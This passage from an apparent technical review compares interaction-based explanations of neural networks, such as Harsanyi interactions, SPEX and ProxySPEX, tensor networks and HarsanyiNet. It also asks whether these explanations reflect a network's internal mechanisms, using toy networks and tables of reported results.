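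Fourier coefficients are robust because they average over all masked samples. If each output has independent noise with variance σ², a Fourier coefficient has noise with variance σ²/2^n, compared with 2^k σ² for a Harsanyi interaction of order k. Dropping small terms also doesn't make errors build up, because the mean squared error over all masked samples equals the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients. For 1 − 0.8^k with ten variables, the constant and the ten single-variable Fourier terms give an R² of 0.95, whereas the 55 salient AND terms reached only 0.39 at their original weights.

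The disadvantage is that simple rules can become long. An AND over two variables turns into four Fourier terms:

x_1x_2 = ¼(1 − χ_1 − χ_2 + χ_12)

where χ_T is the parity function over T. An AND over k variables turns into 2^k Fourier terms, each with an absolute weight of 1/2^k. An OR has the same number of terms with the same absolute weights, except that its constant is 1 − 1/2^k. For parity, the situation is reversed, with one Fourier term and an AND term for every subset.

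A pair's Harsanyi interaction is its joint effect when all the other variables are hidden, whereas four times its Fourier coefficient is that effect averaged over every combination of the others being visible or hidden. With 400 variables, about 200 of the others are visible in a typical combination, so the Fourier measure avoids the objection that Tsai and colleagues raised to scores based on nearly empty inputs. But because this measure averages over many contexts, a nonzero Fourier coefficient for "never" and "fails" could come entirely from a larger AND gate that contains both words, even if the two have no joint effect by themselves.

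### How SPEX finds the coefficients

SPEX also sorts coefficients into sums and then separates them. It draws eight random sets of words. For each of the 256 possible selections of these sets, it shows the model only the words that belong to an odd number of the selected sets. SPEX computes 256 sums from the 256 outputs, and every Fourier coefficient of the model's output falls into one of them. It does this with three separate draws.

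To identify the coefficient that dominates a sum, SPEX repeats the 256 runs with a fixed set of words flipped, hiding those that were visible and showing those that were hidden. F(T) changes sign if the flipped set contains an odd number of the words in T. Across 20 to 55 flips, the pattern of signs identifies T. The flips come from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code, so SPEX can still recover T when smaller coefficients in the same sum corrupt a few of the signs. It then subtracts the coefficients it has found and repeats the search.

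With these settings, SPEX takes 16,128 model runs for inputs of 8 to 11 variables and 43,008 for inputs of about 1,000 to 2,000. For inputs with fewer than 15 variables, this is more runs than testing every masked sample would take. From 15 variables on, SPEX takes fewer, and the difference grows very quickly.

The code also limits the size of the interactions SPEX can find. Kang and colleagues set it to correct up to five errors, and each variable in an interaction counts as one error, so the search is largely confined to sets of at most five variables. They chose this setting because most of the interactions they found had fewer than five variables. The setting is therefore part of the reason SPEX's results are low-order.

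### How well a few coefficients predict the outputs

The SPEX experiments covered three tasks. A DistilBERT model classified film reviews, with words as variables. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, with sentences as variables. It also answered DROP questions that involve counting and arithmetic, with words as variables. For the two question-answering tasks, v measured how likely the model was to generate its original answer. These two experiments therefore cover whole short answers, while the counts from Zhang's group cover single tokens.

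The table gives the average R² on 10,000 random masks per input. The single-variable column shows the better of two methods that give each variable one weight.

| Task | Variables | Fourier terms found | SPEX | Single variables | Singles and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Reviews | 32–63 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews | 256–511 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 | not feasible |
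| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 79 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible |
| DROP | 32–63 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 | not feasible |

The last column shows a fitted model with only single variables and pairs, the comparison that was missing for Zhang's networks. On film reviews of up to 63 words, this model does nearly as well as SPEX, so most of what SPEX captures there could be pairwise. On short HotpotQA inputs, however, singles and pairs reach 0.63, adding trios gives 0.77, and adding sets of four gives 0.84. A question that needs several sentences to answer seems to produce interactions among several sentences, which a gradual accumulation of evidence would not easily explain.

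SPEX also uses few terms. On inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, it predicts the outputs with 79 coefficients about as well as a model of single sentences and pairs, which has between 529 and 2,017.

On long inputs, however, a short list of coefficients is weaker evidence of sparsity. As reviews get longer, SPEX finds fewer coefficients and explains less of the variance. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, it finds 82 and leaves 29% of the variance unexplained. The unexplained variance could be spread over thousands of small coefficients or belong to larger ones that SPEX missed. Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail when a function isn't sparse, but a low R² doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

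For the shortest reviews, those of 8 to 15 words, SPEX used an average of 37% of the possible Fourier coefficients. That list isn't sparse, so a perfect fit on such short inputs is not evidence of sparsity. The 37% isn't directly comparable with the 0.5% to 3.9% implied by the counts of Zhang and colleagues, because SPEX has no salience threshold and doesn't try to find the shortest list.

### Checks against something other than the outputs

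People have labeled the sentences needed to answer each question in HotpotQA, which allows a more direct check on the interactions. SPEX's ten strongest interactions contained more of these sentences than the strongest ones from Faith-Shap and a related index, for every number of masks tested. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-variable interaction consisted of exactly the three labeled sentences. The calculation did not use the labels, so such agreement can't come from the algebra or from a penalty that favors short explanations.

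Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model. They replaced words with a mask token in the text itself, so they didn't need access to the model's internal vectors. The prompt was a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model got it wrong 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a strong interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley" that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

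A small Llama model made the same mistake, but the explanation for its mistake was different. Many words in the last sentence, which says that the reader hasn't stretched yet, pushed the model towards the wrong answer, even though that sentence should make the right answer more obvious. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, as the explanation would predict.

### Hierarchy and ProxySPEX

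Running a large model tens of thousands of times per input takes too much compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), also from Berkeley, reduced the number of runs by using a pattern in SPEX's results. When a large set has a strong Fourier coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too.

The main measure of this hierarchy uses the sets with the k strongest coefficients. Each set's score is the fraction of its subsets with one variable removed that are also among those k sets. If {1,3} and {1} are among them but {3} is not, {1,3} scores one half. On 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, the average score was consistently above 80%.

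Some of that is automatic, because removing the only variable from a single-variable set leaves the empty set, which is nearly always on the list. If half of the listed sets were single variables, the larger sets would need to average only 60% for the total to reach 80%. A stricter measure, which requires every subset of a set to be on the list, falls as k grows, though Butler and colleagues say it still favors a hierarchy.

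ProxySPEX uses the hierarchy by fitting *gradient-boosted trees*, a standard machine-learning method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each tree splits the data on one variable at a time, for example first on whether "never" is visible and then on whether "fails" is. It usually splits on a variable that matters by itself before splitting on others that matter in combination with it, so the method finds hierarchical interactions easily. The researcher runs the model on random masks, trains the trees to predict its outputs, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without running the model again.

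The number of masks is α · n · log₂(n), with α between 2 and 8:

| Task | Variables | n | Model runs, α = 2 | Model runs, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | words | 256–512 | 4,096–9,216 | 16,384–36,864 |
| DROP | words | 256–512 | 4,096–9,216 | 16,384–36,864 |
| HotpotQA | sentences | 64–128 | 768–1,792 | 3,072–7,168 |
| Image captions | image patches and words | 60–85 | 709–1,090 | 2,835–4,358 |

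Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX predicts the outputs as well as SPEX with about a tenth as many runs, and that its R² is roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of a model with only single-variable weights. The review classifier was again DistilBERT, and the network CLIP scored how well images and captions matched. The question-answering tasks used Llama models with 8 billion parameters according to the main text, but the appendix lists one with 3 billion.

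They also found that, for the reviews and captions, the strongest 200 or so Fourier coefficients predict the outputs about as well as the full set of coefficients from the trees. These predictions can still be wrong, because the 200 coefficients also miss anything the trees missed.

The hierarchy describes Fourier coefficients and need not hold for Harsanyi interactions. A single AND gate over five variables has one Harsanyi interaction, on the full set, and none on its smaller subsets. Its Fourier coefficients, however, are the same size for all 32 subsets, which is a perfect hierarchy. A pure AND of "never" and "fails" would therefore produce strong Fourier coefficients for each word separately.

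Butler and colleagues also built a function, the sum of ten parity functions of five variables each, on which ProxySPEX does badly. This function has no Fourier hierarchy and needs hundreds of AND terms. ProxySPEX's good results on real models therefore suggest that the models' outputs are closer to a sum of rules about which words are visible than to a sum of parities. This fits the account of AND and OR interactions from Zhang's group, although the trees are also consistent with other explanations.

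### Whether sparsity carries over between expansions

Researchers can convert Fourier coefficients into Harsanyi interactions with the formula

I(S) = (−2)^{|S|} Σ_{T⊇S} F(T)

where T runs over all sets that contain S. If no Fourier coefficient is nonzero above order d, then no Harsanyi interaction is either. The reverse is also true, because a parity function over T expands into ANDs over subsets of T, and an AND expands into parities over subsets in the same way.

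When the remaining Fourier coefficients are exactly zero, the Harsanyi interactions are also sparse, though their number can grow by a factor that depends on the order. Each Fourier term of order d contributes to at most 2^d Harsanyi interactions, so 200 coefficients of order three or less produce at most 1,600 interactions, which is still very few for an input of 400 words. If the 200 corresponding sets include all of their own subsets, the conversion adds no new sets, and there are at most 200 interactions.

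In real outputs, the small coefficients aren't exactly zero, and they can matter a great deal. The function 1 − 0.8^k is again an example, this time with 400 words. A random mask leaves about 200 of them visible, and the output then differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁹, so a Fourier method would return only a constant. But showing one word alone still raises the output from 0 to 0.2. By the 5% rule, all 400 single words and all 79,800 pairs have salient Harsanyi interactions.

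This happens because low-order Harsanyi interactions depend on nearly empty inputs, which random masks almost never produce. With 400 words, fewer than one mask in 10,000 leaves fewer than 160 or more than 240 visible. AND interactions are easy to calculate from SPEX's approximation, which is why Kang and colleagues regard noise in the AND basis as a solved problem, but the calculation extrapolates from half-masked inputs to empty ones. An error in the coefficient of a k-variable set also becomes 2^k times larger in that set's Harsanyi interaction, or 32 times larger for a set of five variables.

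High-order ANDs are just as hard to detect. An AND among 20 words is active on only about one random mask in a million. Even if it greatly changed the output on the complete text, SPEX would be very unlikely to find it, and missing it would hardly lower R². A high R² on random masks is therefore weak evidence that high-order Harsanyi interactions are absent.

### What the Berkeley results add

SPEX and ProxySPEX have to predict outputs for random masks that they were not fitted to. This is a stronger test than the one Zhang's group usually uses, which fits and checks explanations on the same complete table. A few dozen or a few hundred Fourier terms could not predict the held-out outputs of an arbitrary function. The results are therefore good evidence, from another group, that the outputs of several networks on half-masked inputs have a compact approximation, including on inputs far too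 long for exact methods.

These results don't test how well the approximation holds for the original, unmasked text. A separate experiment comes closer by starting from the complete input and removing the few variables that an explanation identifies as most influential. Removing the variables that ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected with single-variable weights. This shows that the interactions help predict some changes near the complete input, though it doesn't measure how many interactions there are.

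The two groups' evidence is also not fully independent. Butler and colleagues cite the sparsity theorem of Ren, Gao and colleagues as showing that transformers have sparse spectra, but that theorem is about AND interactions, not Fourier coefficients, and it doesn't use any property of transformers. The Berkeley methods assume sparsity and low order when deciding where to search, so they support these properties only to the extent that the terms they find predict new outputs. Neither *SPEX* nor *ProxySPEX* compares trained networks with untrained ones.

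The same methods work when the variables aren't parts of an input. Butler and colleagues treated the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 as variables, using outputs from 300,000 networks that other researchers had trained on random halves of the data. The negative interactions often linked near-duplicate images, which makes sense because a second copy adds little. In another experiment, the variables were 96 attention heads in a language model. Choosing which heads to keep by their interactions preserved more accuracy than choosing by their individual effects.

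### Tensor networks

Two methods from 2026 use *tensor networks*, which compress a large table of numbers into a set of small ones. In the simplest kind, each variable has one small matrix for "visible" and another for "hidden", and multiplying the matrices that match a mask gives the output for that mask. A table has *low rank* if small matrices are enough to represent it.

Low rank is a different assumption from sparsity. The function 1 − 0.8^k, where k is the number of variables present, has a nonzero AND term for every nonempty set of variables, yet 2 × 2 matrices are enough to represent it for any number of variables. AND, OR and parity also have low rank for any number of variables, so with a tensor network there is no need to choose between the AND and Fourier expansions.

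In *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026) train a tensor network to imitate a model, then calculate Shapley values and interaction indices from the network. With n input variables, the index for a pair takes 4(n − 1) evaluations of the network, instead of a number that doubles with each added variable. On standard tabular datasets, they report that this is 25 to 1,000 times as fast as a common sampling method at similar accuracy. The results are exact for the tensor network but only approximate for the original model. If the network's output is within ε of the model's on every masked sample, an interaction index for k variables can still be wrong by up to 2^k ε, so errors can again grow with the order of the interaction.

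The other method, *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), only speeds up the arithmetic that turns a complete table of model outputs into Faith-Shap scores, using tensor networks. With 20 variables, it takes less than ten seconds and avoids the memory problems that stopped the programs Kim and Lee compared it with. But it still requires running the model on all 1,048,576 masked samples first. For a large language model, those runs take most of the computation, so the method doesn't make inputs with hundreds of words practical.

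## Whether interactions describe the network's internal computation

All the evidence so far comes from masking a network's input and recording its output. Two networks with the same outputs on all masked samples have the same interactions, even if they compute those outputs differently. Researchers therefore need evidence from inside the network to find out whether interactions also describe how it computes its outputs.

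### Two networks with the same interactions

Two tiny made-up networks illustrate the problem. Both have two inputs, x_1 for "green" and x_2 for "hand". Each input equals 1 when its word is visible and 0 when it is masked.

Network A: output = 2·max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 1)

Network B: output = x_1 + x_2 − max(0, x_1 − x_2) − max(0, x_2 − x_1)

Each max(0, …) is a hidden unit, so A has one and B has two.

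| Words kept | Hidden unit in A | Hidden units in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| "hand" | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

Both networks have a single interaction, of size 2, between the two words. This describes the mechanism in A well, because the hidden unit is active only when both words are visible. B has no such unit. Each word adds 1 to the output through a direct connection, and the hidden units cancel that 1 when the other word is missing. They are inactive when both words are visible.

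A and B are different functions. If both inputs are 0.5, A outputs 0 and B outputs 1. The masked samples never include a half-visible word, so the interactions can't reflect this difference.

### The case for interactions

Zhang and colleagues attribute interactions to the whole network, not to single neurons or circuits (groups of components that carry out a task together). Their main argument, besides how closely interactions match the network's outputs, is that interactions transfer between inputs and between models while individual neurons don't. They conclude that interactions may be a more fundamental aspect of what networks represent. On this view, networks A and B encode the same thing, because only the whole network's response to the words matters.

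*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, also from Zhang's group, adds two arguments. First, a middle-layer neuron in a fully connected network can depend on every part of the input, so no particular region gives it a meaning, whereas an interaction always belongs to specific words or patches. Second, researchers can count interactions to measure how much a layer has learned in total, which they can't do by matching neurons to human concepts.

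These are good reasons to find interactions useful, but the transfer argument is weak evidence about internal computation. The interaction in network A transfers perfectly to network B, even though their hidden units do different things. Two networks that have learned the same task well will give similar outputs and so have similar interactions, but their neurons need not match. Renumbering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output, so a fair test of neuron transfer would first have to pair up neurons that respond to the same inputs. The main text of the 2026 paper reports no experiment measuring how well neurons transfer.

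Zhang and colleagues call their explanation a projection and describe interactions as an "analytical lens". They accept that the explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function" that the network models. For language models, they suggest thinking of interactions roughly as phrases the network has learned, though not always phrases a person would pick out.

This concession is about the function, the mapping from inputs to outputs. It applies even more strongly to the mechanism, because many mechanisms can compute the same function. For example, 2x_1 − 2·max(0, x_1 − x_2) has the same output as network B for every pair of inputs, but uses one hidden unit instead of two.

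### Interactions in the middle layers

The layerwise study, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2024, extends interactions to a network's intermediate layers. The decomposition needs a single output, but a middle layer produces thousands of numbers. The researchers therefore freeze the network and train a *linear classifier*, which can only weight features and add them up, on each layer's features to do the network's own task. The classifier's log-odds for the correct category serve as v for that layer, and the usual AND-OR fit extracts the interactions.

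They then compare each layer with the final output. If an interaction has the same sign in both, the smaller of the two sizes counts as *overlap*. Any excess in the layer counts as *forgotten*, and any excess in the final output counts as *new*. If the signs differ, there is no overlap. The table applies this to three invented pair interactions.

| Pair | Middle layer | Final output | Overlap | Forgotten | New |
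|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eye, nose | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| eye, ear | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| nose, mouth | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| total strength | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The middle layer has 2 of the 5 units of strength in the final output, so its *completeness* is 40%. It has 4 units in total, and the network later drops 2 of them, so its *redundancy* is 50%. The researchers calculate both measures separately for each order.

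The experiments covered a seven-layer fully connected network, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and two BERT models on film reviews. The variables were 10 patches of each digit, 12 patches of each photograph or the words of a ten-word sentence. At the final output, the image networks averaged 21.8 salient interactions per digit and 45.6 per photograph, or about 1.1% and 0.6% of the possible AND and OR terms. The threshold for salience was 5% of the strongest effect across all images, which is stricter for most images than a threshold set separately for each one.

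The paper shows completeness and redundancy in charts and describes the trends in words. It concludes that in most networks, the early and middle layers learn the interactions that the network finally uses, along with many redundant ones, which later layers remove. But its own descriptions of individual networks vary more than this:

| Network | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
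| ResNet-20, both image tasks | Learn the final interactions | Continue to learn them | Mainly drop high-order interactions |
| Seven-layer network and VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | Have few that a classifier can use | Gradually learn them, with little redundancy | Change little |
| BERT and DistilBERT, film reviews | Have few of the final interactions | Learn them along with many redundant ones | Drop the redundant ones, mostly of high order |

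The BERT models fit the general conclusion best, at least in their middle and late layers. The seven-layer network also learned few redundant interactions on two tabular datasets.

### What a linear classifier can reveal

The layerwise study uses the network's internal features, so it gets closer to the mechanism than the earlier experiments. But it trains a new classifier on each layer, so the measured interactions belong to a new network made of the original layers up to that layer and the classifier. They show what information is easy to read from a layer, but the original network may not use that information.

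Suppose a layer's features include both the shape of an object and the color of its background, and the next layer ignores the color. If color helps to predict the category, the classifier will use it. Interactions between background patches will then appear in this layer and disappear later, so the study will count them as forgotten, although the network never used them to classify anything. The paper's appendix acknowledges that a classifier may not reflect what the original model uses. The researchers respond that their results show this very mismatch, since middle layers have many redundant features that later layers discard. This doesn't establish whether the original network ever relied on those features.

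Some of the trend across layers also follows from the method. In a convolutional network, each early feature depends on only a small region of the image. A linear classifier adds these features up, so two patches can't interact in its score for a category unless a single feature depends on both. The log-odds combine the scores of all ten categories, which can reintroduce some interaction. Classifiers on early layers would therefore have few high-order interactions even if the network's weights were random.

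The AND-OR fit is also unstable, and the study would count any differences this causes between layers as new or forgotten interactions. The researchers found that neighboring layers have similar interactions, so instability can't account for everything. They also got almost the same results for a ResNet-20 when they allowed the fit to adjust the outputs by 3%, 4% or 5%.

The same study adds small random noise to the inputs and finds that high-order interactions are less stable than low-order ones. The researchers checked that the noise was about equally large relative to the image patches at every order, but they checked only the inputs. Small errors in the outputs can still disturb high-order interactions most.

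### A network built from AND units

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) took the opposite approach in *HarsanyiNet* and designed a network whose internal units are AND terms. They wanted to calculate exact Shapley values without running the network thousands of times. This work also comes from Zhang's group.

Each unit in a HarsanyiNet must meet two requirements. Its value depends only on a particular set of input variables, called its *receptive field*, and masking any variable in that set makes the value zero. To satisfy these requirements, each unit gets its input from a few chosen units in an earlier layer, its *children*, and calculates its value in three steps:

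1. Add up the children's values, using learned weights.
2. Multiply the sum by 1 if every child is nonzero, and by 0 otherwise.
3. Replace a negative result with 0.

In the first layer, the children are the input variables, and a masked variable has the value 0. Masking a variable therefore switches off every first-layer unit that uses it, then every unit that depends on those, and so on. A unit's receptive field is the union of its children's receptive fields. The network learns which children each unit should have during training.

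The final output is a weighted sum of the units in all layers. Suppose unit a has the receptive field {1,2} and contributes 4 to the output, unit b has {3} and contributes 1, and unit c has a and b as children and contributes 3. The output is 8, and the interactions are I({1,2}) = 4, I({3}) = 1 and I({1,2,3}) = 3. Dividing each contribution equally among the variables in its receptive field gives Shapley values of 3, 3 and 2 for variables 1, 2 and 3. Calculating these values takes only one run of the network.

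Chen and colleagues compared HarsanyiNet with ShapNets, an earlier design with the same purpose. The table gives classification accuracy.

| Dataset | HarsanyiNet | Shallow ShapNet | Deep ShapNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.16% | 40.18% | 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.34% | 20.48% | 73.51% |
| Census income | 84.57% | 84.14% | 84.72% |
| Yeast proteins | 59.91% | 57.17% | 59.70% |
| TV news | 82.20% | 79.72% | 82.46% |

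HarsanyiNet's Shapley values had errors of around 10⁻⁷ or less, which is only rounding error. The shallow ShapNet was similarly exact, but it allows interactions among only a few variables and did badly on images. The deep ShapNet had errors between 0.13 and 0.89.

HarsanyiNet also came close to ordinary networks on two harder image tasks. It reached 95.48% on photographs of flowers, compared with 97.9% for a ResNet-50, and 96.75% on chest X-rays, compared with 96.3% for a specialized network. Each training epoch took about twice as long as for an ordinary network of similar size.

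For images, the input variables are positions in a grid of features, not pixels. For the flower and X-ray images, an ordinary pretrained VGG-16 network produced those features, so the AND units handled only the computation that came after VGG-16 had combined the pixels.

These results show that a network made of AND units can do such tasks well, and they support the idea that the tasks don't need very many interactions. The CIFAR-10 version has ten layers of units over a 16 × 16 grid, so it can have at most 2,560 different interactions among its 256 variables, out of 2^256 possible sets.

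But HarsanyiNet doesn't show that ordinary networks compute in this way. Its units behave as AND terms because the second step forces them to, and ordinary networks have no such step. Many designs can learn the same task, so the success of one is not evidence about how the others work.

Even in a HarsanyiNet, an interaction doesn't identify a single unit. If two units have the same receptive field, the interaction for that set of inputs is the sum of their contributions. Contributions of +3 and −3 would give an interaction of zero, even though both units respond to exactly that combination of inputs. In the CIFAR-10 version, 512 units at each grid position share a receptive field, so their contributions are added into one interaction.

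### What circuit and feature studies claim

In circuit studies, researchers make claims about the network's components themselves. They disable a component, often an attention head (a part of a language model that moves information between words), and measure what changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which heads in layers 2 to 4 detect simple grammatical relations and heads in later layers combine these into longer-range ones. Removing early heads damages both simple and complex syntax, while removing late heads damages only complex syntax. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examines interactions within a group of heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2, an early language model. In all 36 pairs between two sets of these heads, each head had less effect once the other was disabled, which the literature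 describes as an AND structure. A backup head's effect instead rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were missing. In feature studies, researchers look for patterns of activity within a layer that correspond to something recognizable. Both kinds of study describe a mechanism, though the description may be wrong, whereas an AND interaction between "green" and "hand" doesn't refer to any component.

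### Linking an interaction to a mechanism

A researcher could connect the two approaches by finding components that seem to produce a salient interaction, disabling them and recalculating all the interactions. The researcher could also copy the components' activity from a run with both words visible into a run with one word masked. If those components encode the presence of both words, the output should rise as though the masked word were visible. The table shows both tests on networks A and B.

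| Test | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair interaction after disabling the hidden units | 0 | 0 |
| Single-word interactions after disabling them | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Output on both words after disabling them | 0 | 2 |
| Output on "green" alone, with hidden activity copied from the full input | 2 | 1 |

Disabling the hidden units removes the pair interaction in both networks, but the networks differ in the other three rows. In A, the hidden unit produces the whole effect of the pair. In B, disabling the hidden units reveals the separate effects of the two words but doesn't change the output on the full input.

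A real component may affect several interactions. In the HarsanyiNet example, disabling unit a also switches off unit c, which removes both I({1,2}) and I({1,2,3}). Cutting only the connection from a to the output would remove I({1,2}) but leave I({1,2,3}) intact. A researcher should therefore expect changes in larger interactions that build on the same components, and compare them with the changes after disabling other components that matter equally to the output.

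These tests are feasible for small models. A pair interaction depends on only four masked samples, so testing each of the 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2 would take 576 runs per sentence. Recalculating every interaction among ten words for each head would take about 147,000 runs.

The result may depend on how the researcher intervenes. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measures the same circuit's effect in two ways, by setting its components to zero and by copying their activity from another input. The two measurements differed on all five examples, by 0.224 to 0.852. Replacing a component's activity raises much the same problem as choosing a baseline value for a missing word.

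A limited search found no published experiment that traces a Harsanyi interaction between input variables to particular neurons or attention heads, though one may exist. The pruning study described earlier measures interactions after removing weights in bulk, so it shows which orders of interaction survive but not which components produce them. Butler and colleagues calculated interactions among 96 attention heads, but they used the heads as the variables instead of the words.

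Zhang's group hopes people will eventually correct networks by editing their interactions, an approach it calls *communicative learning*. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* lists fixing incorrect concepts as a possible use but doesn't test it. Such editing might not require knowing how the network produces an interaction. An interaction is a sum of outputs, so a researcher could penalize an unwanted interaction during further training until it shrank. This could work on both network A and network B, so its success wouldn't reveal how either network had produced the interaction.
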